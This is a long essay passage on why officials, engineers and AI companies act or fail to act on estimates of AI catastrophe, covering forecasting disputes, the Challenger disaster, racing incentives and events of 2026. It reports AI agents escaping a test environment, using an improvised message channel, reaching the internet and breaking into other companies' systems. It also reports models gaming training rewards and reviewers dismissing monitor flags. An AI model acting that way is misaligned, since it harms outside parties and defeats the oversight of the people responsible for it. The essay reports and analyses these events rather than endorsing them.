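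Carlsmith concluded that "realization is an art distinct from belief". A patient already believes that she will die one day, but takes it in only when she sees her scans. Newman and Gendler make similar distinctions with their concepts of real assent and alief. Carlsmith thinks that if the patient can tell in advance what she will learn from the scans, she should try to learn it now. Likewise, he says that people who expect much more capable models should be as worried today as they expect to be when they encounter them.

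### The arithmetic of being frightened later

Suppose a civil servant thinks there is an 80% chance that a coming model will be frighteningly capable. (Carlsmith's example was GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote.) She would put the chance of doom at 50% if she met such a model, and at 10% if the model turned out to be unimpressive. Her estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

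From a distance, though, she can't feel how much the model would frighten her. She guesses she would be at 20% if the model arrived, and her total comes out much lower.

| | If the frightening model comes (80%) | If it does not (20%) | Estimate today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her reaction on meeting it | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| Her guess from a distance | 20% | 10% | 18% |

Carlsmith points out that the second row exposes her to a losing bet. Suppose a bookmaker asks her to agree now that, if the frightening model arrives, she will sell him a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in the event of doom. Assume the winnings could be collected. She agrees because she expects to value the ticket at $20. When the model arrives, she puts the probability of doom at 50%, so she has to sell for $30 a ticket she now values at $50.

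With two more trades, the bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money. Once he has the ticket, he sells it back to her for $45, which leaves her $15 down whether or not doom follows. To cover the case where the model never comes, he also has her bet on its arrival at her own odds, so that she wins $2 if it comes and loses $8 if it doesn't. Overall, she ends up $13 down if the model comes and $8 down if it doesn't. The bookmaker only needs to know how she will react to the model, which she failed to foresee.

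To avoid such bets, her estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. This limits how likely she can think a large increase is. If her estimate today is p, and q is the chance that it will one day be at least x times as high, those cases alone add at least q × x × p to the average. The other cases can't add less than zero, so q × x × p can't be more than p, and q can't be more than 1/x. She should never think it more than 50% likely that her estimate will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

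The civil servant breaks this rule with her estimate of 18%. She should give that estimate at most a 36% chance (18 divided by 50) of ever reaching 50%, but she gives an 80% chance to the event that will raise it to that level.

She can follow the rule and still think her worry will probably rise. At 42%, she has an 80% chance of going up 8 points and a 20% chance of going down 32, so the average change is zero. Carlsmith borrows another example from the researcher Katja Grace. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is 8%. A mile on, they will probably fail to see a "no waterfall" sign, and the risk will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe can similarly expect to become a little more worried as it approaches. If her estimate jumps from 8%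 to 50% when she sees the river she expected, there was something wrong with the original estimate.

Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these figures implied a risk of about 8% if such systems existed, but he realised that he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk warranted if he were facing them. He soon more than doubled his estimate. He also applied the rule to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had suggested a risk of 1 in 5 million. Someone who holds that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that they will ever raise it to 1%.

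### Which of the two numbers is wrong?

The civil servant's estimates are inconsistent, but that doesn't mean 42% is right. She could also decide now not to trust her reaction when the model arrives. Carlsmith accepts this for people afraid of flying. They know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimates in advance. With AI, he trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more by then.

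That is a good reason if the future self has learned something about what the model does, and a poor one if he is only more frightened. Two of Carlsmith's main illustrations, war and a terminal diagnosis, don't settle which it would be. He writes that a journalist may have an accurate casualty count while a soldier knows what a casualty means. But like the homeowner after a single flood, the soldier has learned how bad the harm is, not how likely it is. If realisation works like this, it should change the size of the harm in an expected-loss calculation but not the probability. The civil servant might then have good reason to do more about an 18% risk without raising the estimate to 42%.

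Carlsmith warns that people who urge others to ignore their gut may be trying to get past a useful defence. He adds that the gut can react too little to something seen up close, because a machine that does something astonishing in an ordinary flat no longer seems like what one feared. His own worry varies from day to day, possibly because he can't keep all the evidence in mind at once. He also cautions against defending an old estimate just to look consistent, since it may have been wrong.

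Carlsmith also notes that feeling the danger vividly isn't always good for a person. A student replied to him in *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*. About six months earlier, the student had come to feel both that he would die one day and that AI might kill everyone. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, put off exams, and cared less about helping others and more about protecting himself. He also examined his beliefs about AI more closely, but thought this benefit was small. Carlsmith answered that how to handle such feelings well is a separate question from what they indicate about the truth.

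This is one person's experience, and the student lists reasons why it may not generalise, including a history of obsessive rumination. A more widely relevant reason is that he had always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. People like him need not try to change their feelings, but the case for trying is stronger for those who don't act without feeling.

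### Desires that survive the facts

Carlsmith asks about beliefs, but we can also ask whether the engineer's wish to carry on is reasonable. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt called a desire irrational if it would not survive repeated confrontation with the relevant information, at a suitable time and "in a[n] ideally vivid way". Nobody may use prestige, praise, rewards or artificially induced moods to influence the result. Any desire that isn't irrational counts as rational. Peter Railton, quoted in Loeb (1995), also required vividness, defining a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed".

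On this view, an engineer who wants to release a model on schedule should repeatedly review, in detail, the facts about what it might do. If she then no longer wants to release it, both her original wish and the calm she felt about it were irrational.

The test is too lenient. Sennett points out that an alcoholic may go on wanting to drink even after he has lost his job and family and knows exactly why. Brandt accepted that a desire counts as rational if it was learned so early that nothing can remove it. An engineer's ambition would also pass the test if no fact could change it. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* adds that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation, and so describes a psychologically healthy desire rather than a rational one.

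Velleman's objection matters more for AI risk. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) discusses Brandt's case of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask which job he would prefer after vividly representing the relevant facts to himself. Velleman objects that the same facts can be vividly represented in more than one way, so the answer may depend on which representation the professor uses.

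The engineer has the same difficulty with a 10% risk of extinction. She can picture an empty city, or she can picture the nine futures in ten in which everyone is alive, perhaps with a cure for her father's illness. Both pictures are vivid and neither is false. The philosopher Sinhababu, as quoted by Miyazono, holds that a desire has stronger effects the more vividly a person represents the things she associates with its object. If so, picturing the empty city will strengthen her wish to stop, and picturing the cure will strengthen her wish to go on. If she pictures both, she needs a way to decide how much each should count. Vividness doesn't provide one, but the probabilities might.

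### Feelings dressed up as numbers

All this assumes the probabilities deserve some trust. In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should place almost no trust in these estimates. They know of only three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic, and they think all three fail for AI existential risk.

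One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Forecasters have tried comparing AI with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can't learn from either whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Deaths caused by today's AI don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects that a trend line through those deaths would give a very low risk, but for current technology, not the future systems people worry about.

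Another way is to calculate the number from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often a large one should occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". If they are right, asking whether feeling should follow the number makes little sense, because the number started as somebody's feeling. They add that politicians then turn the number back into a feeling. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling it optimistic.

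Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is no reason to trust her estimates of very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the questions cover all probabilities evenly, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome.

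This is a weakness of ordinary forecasting records, but it depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the second forecaster answers 500 unrelated questions, all about one-in-a-million events, and says 1% each time. She should expect about five of the events to happen. Almost certainly none will, though her own figures give that result a chance of less than 1% (0.99^500). So a few hundred well-chosen questions could show that her estimates are too high. They still wouldn't show that someone who judges other rare events well can also judge AI, and methodical critics and defenders both seem to accept this part of the argument.

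Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high P(doom) shows commitment to the cause. They leave out reasons the estimates might be too low because, in their view, those who want to restrict people's freedom have to prove their case. That may be a fair rule for governments, but it means their essay isn't a balanced assessment of the risk.

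### The tournament that changed few minds

If the estimates rested on shared evidence, well-informed people who argued for months should move closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a test of this, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers paid participants for persuading others.

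Narayanan and Kapoor report that, in a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. The organisers wrote that "few minds were changed", and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

If they had to trust either group, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more. Later results make that harder to defend. By September 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI benchmarks and contests. For those four, the superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. The superforecasters had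 given AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Someone who thinks AI is safe mainly because it will advance slowly should have become more worried after that. But these results don't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. The Institute also found no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts and their estimates of long-run risk.

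In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024) defended forecasting in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, speaking for herself rather than her employer, the forecasting platform Metaculus. She argued, among other things, that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. The tournament supports this for AI progress, but so far it gives little help in choosing between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

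### Probabilities too small to count

One can also argue for ignoring some probabilities even when they are accurate. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and says he will otherwise use magic to kill a trillion people. You think there is one chance in a billion that he can. The expected loss from refusing is a thousand lives, so minimising expected loss means handing over the wallet. If you are more sceptical, he can name a larger number. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. One can avoid giving in to every such threat by treating probabilities below some threshold as zero.

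Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in arguments about extinction. Some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. On that view, any probability of extinction, however doubtful, makes preventing it everyone's first priority.

Any risk falls below a threshold if it is divided into short enough periods, as when drivers consider the risk of only one trip at a time. The threshold would have to apply to the whole risk, and it isn't always obvious what that includes.

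Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price accepts that the mugging is a reasonable worry but says it isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". He argues that, in general, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

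Price's reply works against the threshold argument, because even 0.38% is 1 in 263, and no sensible threshold would exclude a risk that large. It works less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't accept the claimed probabilities. But someone can doubt an estimate without having a tiny one of their own. The minister who gave the experts' 10% only a one in ten chance of being sound was still left with 1%. To get down to one in a million, he would have to be 99.999% sure that the experts are wrong, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that nobody can know.

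Price doesn't address another form of the threshold argument, in which the risk is large but the difference one person can make to it is tiny. An engineer who could lower the chance of extinction by one in a million might dismiss that as too small to count. If 100,000 people each had such an opportunity and their efforts added up, they could together remove a 10% risk, but all of it would remain if each of them reasoned as the engineer did.

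### What an uncertain estimate can justify

How much the disagreement matters depends on what a government is considering. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive and value each life at $1 million, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. A $10 billion safety programme that cut the risk by 1% of its current level would then be worth its cost at any probability of extinction above 0.0125%. Both medians from the tournament are far above that, so the government can go ahead without deciding who is right.

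A long halt to AI development that costs $10 trillion and cuts the risk by a tenth would break even at a risk of 1.25%. It would be worth its cost at the experts' estimate of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. The ordinary average of the two is 1.69%, which is high enough to justify the halt, but the geometric average (the square root of their product) is 1.07%, which is too low. Bates, whose essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* put the risk at about 1.6%, similarly warns that averages mislead when the inputs differ by orders of magnitude. The ordinary average is the right one for expected loss if each group is equally likely to be correct, but a government relying on it would be spending $10 trillion on the basis of a figure that neither group's median forecaster gave.

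The effect of the halt is just as uncertain. If it cut the risk by a twentieth instead of a tenth, the break-even point would double to 2.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay objects that, given the uncertainty, they can't be confident of this either.

Price also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about who bears the burden of proof. Price puts it on those who want to set the danger aside, because wrongly ignoring it could do so much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict others, because a government owes the people it restricts a reason they can accept. A passage by the philosopher Heather Douglas, which Price quotes, is compatible with both views. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having so that they miss as few real ones as possible, while criminal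 courts let some guilty people go so that they convict as few innocent ones as possible.

An unreliable estimate is enough to justify investigating a danger. The same is mostly true of testing models, preparing for accidents and paying for safety research. A ban on releasing certain models needs stronger evidence because it takes something from people who may have done no harm, and a survey average is poor evidence to show them. A government that wants such powers needs evidence about particular systems, such as a test in which a model does something dangerous, and it can say in advance which results would count as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates. They also recommend forecasting AI's measurable progress and effects instead of extinction.

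An official can do most of this without feeling afraid. Fear might prompt her to calculate whether a measure is worthwhile, but it shouldn't change the answer. If she knows that the measure breaks even at 0.0125% and that even the sceptics' median is thirty times higher, she has enough reason to approve it.

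## Why the people who build the systems carry on

The engineers who train AI models know them better than any official does, and most also go to work as usual. Some don't believe the estimates of catastrophe, but others gave those estimates themselves, and their behaviour is harder to explain.

### Engineers who do not believe the estimates

In 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about the standard arguments for existential risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of these interviews. Field turned the nine most important into survey statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

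Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, apparently because they think the danger deserves attention but less than it gets.

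Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew nothing about it beyond the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

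Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence is weak. With a correlation of −0.23, familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and worried people may learn safety terms because they are worried. The safety researchers, about one respondent in eleven, could have produced much of the correlation. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could equally attribute their concern to unfamiliarity with engineering.

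Field also tested the idea more directly by having each respondent read one of four randomly chosen passages. Three were warnings about technological dangers, and the fourth was an AI news story that didn't mention extinction. The warnings had no significant effect on people's beliefs. But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could have detected only a large effect.

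Some respondents had objections that defining terms would not answer. One complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and another thought that slow damage to society was a greater danger than rogue AI. Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by others in their field to philosophical arguments, and this preference may be a better clue to what would persuade them. Fewer than 20 of Field's respondents were engineers or researchers in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about the staff of frontier developers.

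### Engineers who believe them

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years working on the early stages of model training there and at OpenAI. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

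Evan Hubinger agreed and gave his figure of more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who also leads safety research at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (TheWrap, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, 2026).

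Marks was giving his impression, not a survey result, and people who fear AI may be more likely to join Anthropic. Still, these people don't lack information. They know the arguments, work with the models and state high probabilities without being asked.

Coxon gave different reasons why people at OpenAI and Anthropic keep building AI. At OpenAI, he wrote, "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they think nobody else will act responsibly (Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of his posts). If he is right, a more vivid warning might help at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic.

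### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

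Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The 24 safe flights before it, like twenty years without a catastrophe, were weak evidence of safety, since even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight there was a 79% chance that all of them would return. The accident was much stronger evidence of the risk, because a first loss on the 25th flight is nearly 800 times as likely at 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000.

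NASA managers had come to accept damage that should have alarmed them. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach the O-rings. On one earlier flight, it had burned a third of the way through one. Managers described this as a safety factor of three, because the seal would have failed only if the gas had burned all the way through. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no burning at all, so the damage meant that something was wrong.

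The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she describes how engineers and managers found unexpected damage, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. The next time they saw such damage, it no longer surprised them. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted.

Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, though in a culture used to tight budgets and deadlines. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather, but they could not prove to NASA's usual standard that cold made the seals fail. The company's own managers overruled them.

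At NASA, senior managers gave the lowest estimates of risk, so believing their engineers would have helped. If Marks is right, concern at AI companies instead rises with seniority, so passing engineers' worries up to management would achieve much less.

### Near misses that look like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to assess the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or was a near miss, escaping failure only by luck. People rated the manager whose mission was a near miss about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and well above the one whose mission failed.

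In another experiment, people decided whether to drive a rover on Mars through dangerous weather. Those who knew that earlier drives in such weather had caused no damage were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same information about the odds. They felt safer, although the luck on earlier drives did not reduce the danger of the next one.

A near miss can also make people more cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported in 2012 that people took fewer precautions against hurricanes after a near miss that seemed to show they could withstand one, and more after a near miss that showed how easily they could have been harmed. Most of these experiments used imaginary choices and came from the same small team, so the size of the effects in real organisations is uncertain.

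OpenAI had near misses of its own before July 2026, when its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around late May, staff saw one agent using an improvised channel for messages and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about similar activity, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes these details from OpenAI's technical report, in which the company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

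This looks like the pattern Vaughan describes, but she documented years of accepted damage, whereas these two episodes happened within about a month. Different people handled the two warnings, and the second group may simply have misjudged what it saw. The second episode would be better evidence of normalisation if the staff on duty had known about the first and treated the new one as routine.

Anthropic reports a similar problem in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, some of which rewarded models for cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in use longer. By spring 2026, the company was creating tasks faster than it could check them. Reviewers with too many flags to examine may miss a real problem without deciding that cheating is acceptable. In this case, more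 reviewers might help more than a stronger sense of danger.

### When stopping alone achieves little

Competition could explain why a developer carries on even if everyone there is constantly aware of the danger. Suppose two companies are building the same kind of system, and the total risk of catastrophe is 10% if both continue. The risk falls to 2% if both stop, but only to 9% if one stops, because the other will probably build the system anyway.

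Each company is worth $1 trillion if both continue or both stop. A company that stops alone loses most of its market and is worth $0.1 trillion, while its rival grows to $1.5 trillion. Both companies are worth nothing after a catastrophe. The table shows each company's value multiplied by the chance of no catastrophe.

| | Rival continues | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company continues | 90% × $1 trillion = $0.90 trillion | 91% × $1.5 trillion = $1.37 trillion |
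| Company stops | 91% × $0.1 trillion = $0.09 trillion | 98% × $1 trillion = $0.98 trillion |

Each company is better off continuing whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both stopped. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

A vivid belief in the danger does not change the company's decision to continue, but a stronger belief makes it want an agreement more. Even if the company put the total risk at 99%, and stopping alone would reduce it to 98%, it would still expect to be worth five times as much by continuing as by stopping. If all the risks in the example seem twice as large, continuing is still the better choice for each company, but the benefit of both stopping rises from $0.08 trillion to $0.16 trillion.

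However, this company cares only about its own value. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million deaths on average, and stopping alone costs the company about $0.8 trillion. It should therefore stop, even alone, if it values each life at more than about $10,000. Competition by itself cannot explain why people who fear for humanity and could stop their company carry on.

Such people must also believe that stopping on their own would do no good or would do harm. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful to control, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. The company states in its new policy that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the result could be "a world that is less safe", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the example, the risk might rise to 11%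 if the more careful company stopped. If its staff believed this, imagining the catastrophe more vividly would make them work harder to stay ahead.

That reasoning could be correct, but it also supports what the company has commercial reasons to do. Marks himself names both commercial incentives and the belief in a race against less responsible developers as motives. People may not check an argument very carefully when they have a financial reason to accept it.

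A single engineer has even less effect on the total risk than a company does. If an engineer resigns, the company can usually hire another, so one who believes the estimate might reasonably stay and try to make the system safer. Marks gives this as his reason for working at Anthropic.

### Telling competition from low salience

Easy precautions help to separate the two explanations. Competition can explain why a company won't halt training for a year, but not why it neglects a check that takes an afternoon and loses it no customers. Stopping one test on June 27 would probably have been a very small setback for OpenAI, so fear of losing the market is an unlikely reason for letting the test run. Its staff may instead have misjudged the danger or not had it in mind.

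The reason a company changes course is also a clue to why it had carried on. If the danger lacked salience, a reminder or an unpleasant experience should be enough to change its course, even if rivals carry on as before, whereas a company held back by competition should change only when it expects its rivals to do the same.

Researchers could also ask engineers, anonymously, what they would do if every rival verifiably stopped. An engineer who carries on because of competition should say she would stop too, and should already have some idea of how long she would stop and what she would want to see before starting again. Someone who had never thought much about the danger would have to work out her answer on the spot. Marks says many staff "desperately want to slow down", but nobody seems to have published a survey that asks this question.

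### What changed in the summer of 2026

AI researchers had been publishing estimates of catastrophe for about ten years when OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. The agents were trying to do well on a cybersecurity test. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Both companies then described what they had paused, OpenAI in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic in its report of August 31. Some of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

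| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the incident; it restarted them case by case, and many involving its next model, Astra, were still paused on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28; on September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
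| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside organisations, and briefly its own | Both were running again by August 31 |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning on higher-risk tasks | Several weeks for most; some tasks were still paused on August 31 |

These pauses are evidence against a strict version of the competition account, because neither company waited for an agreement before pausing. But a company doesn't lose its market by pausing for a few weeks. The pauses show that developers can tolerate short delays, and that competition did not force them to run every test and training run without interruption.

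The companies also took precautions they could have taken earlier. OpenAI had not been monitoring all the runs in which models used tools, and Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence around its tests. Both had known for years that models might misbehave. Low salience plausibly explains some of these gaps, but OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the runs it monitors, so cost may have mattered there.

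Anthropic checked its records for accidents only after OpenAI disclosed one. That disclosure was enough to prompt the check, but Anthropic paused its tests after it found that its own models had already broken into real systems.

The company had also taken costly steps before any of this became public. In February, it discarded three days of training after seeing a model learn to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, and that spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A developer doesn't seem to need a public disaster to slow down. But in these cases, too, staff were responding to specific problems they could see and fix, and an engineer can't work out what to repair from an estimate of 10%.

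### A letter that asks for a brake

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories when the statement launched, including Dario Amodei. By the next day there were 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) also lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta as signatories.

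The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, in case they became necessary. They did not ask for a pause. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The two-company example predicts this response from people who take the danger seriously but feel trapped, since a stronger belief in the danger makes them keener on an agreement but no more willing to stop alone.

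Signing required little of them, however. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to write the statement, and a company that intended to carry on could still have signed it. The movement also began before the July break-ins. On June 4, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, four months after withdrawing its promise to pause alone.

The incidents may still have made an agreement easier to reach. Coxon thought that "warning shots" like the Hugging Face attack had made one easier among American companies, though he still expected a global race. A company is more willing to slow down if it expects its rivals to do the same, and after July each company knew that the others had also seen what could go wrong. If this shared knowledge made agreement easier, the incidents reduced the competitive pressure against slowing down as well as making the danger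 more salient.

### Incident, reputation or regulation

OpenAI gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy. The incident explains the first pauses better, because OpenAI stopped the risky research runs immediately afterwards but announced its concern about Astra only on August 7. The two companies also paused the same kind of work that had gone wrong, namely tests and training in which models could act on other computers.

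It is less clear whether the incident worked by frightening people or by informing them. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", which suggests fear, but he had also learned that OpenAI's safeguards didn't work. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. Yet in an essay of September 2026, quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that he had become convinced only "over the last few months" that developers must slow their progress as well as invest in prevention. So the 25% estimate alone had not convinced him. He discussed the Hugging Face attack at length, but he also pointed to how fast the models were improving, which may have persuaded him just as much.

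Reputation probably played some part, since a company whose models break into other people's systems has reason to look careful. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The poll ended on September 20, well after the pauses began, so it cannot have caused them, though executives may have expected such a reaction. But a company concerned only with appearances would probably have paused something more visible than internal training runs.

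Regulation is harder to rule out. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI only in late August, after the two-week pause had ended, and other states asked it to preserve documents. But breaking into another company's computers creates legal risks that a firm's lawyers would have recognised at once, and the federal government was already planning to review new models. Anthropic's measures in February and April are the best evidence that developers sometimes act without such pressure. It would help to know what each company's lawyers advised in July, and whether developers with no incidents of their own paused anything.

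Whatever the mix of causes, the pauses were a response to break-ins, not to estimates of extinction. Some security experts think that is the right level of response, arguing that the known incidents call for tighter oversight rather than panic (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). OpenAI restarted its largest training run once it had stricter safety and security requirements. Eleven days later, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic still had no plan for the danger behind his 10% estimate.

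## Why governments wait

The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 turned to the American government because a government can slow every developer at once. But governments have reasons to wait, and one of the best documented is that voters seldom reward them for preventing a disaster.

### Votes for relief, none for preparation

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in nearly every American county, across the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and $195 million on preparedness, such as flood control.

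"Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Voters gave the president's party no measurable credit for preparedness, but they did reward relief spending, at about one vote per $27,000. At these rates, $27 million of relief would win about 1,000 votes, while the same amount spent on preparedness would prevent about $199 million of damage in one cycle with no measurable gain in votes.

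These are averages, so if governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next dollar spent on preparedness would prevent less than the average dollar does. The data are also consistent with a small electoral reward for preparedness, but not with one as large as the reward for relief.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not spending on preparedness. The delay in preparedness's benefits, which may arrive under another president, doesn't seem to explain this, because voters didn't reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term either. They also responded no more to large projects than to small ones. Poor visibility is probably not the whole problem, since voters didn't reward relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, which people could hardly have missed. Living with disasters doesn't seem to help either,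 since Americans in fire-prone and hurricane-prone areas are no keener on preparedness spending than people elsewhere.

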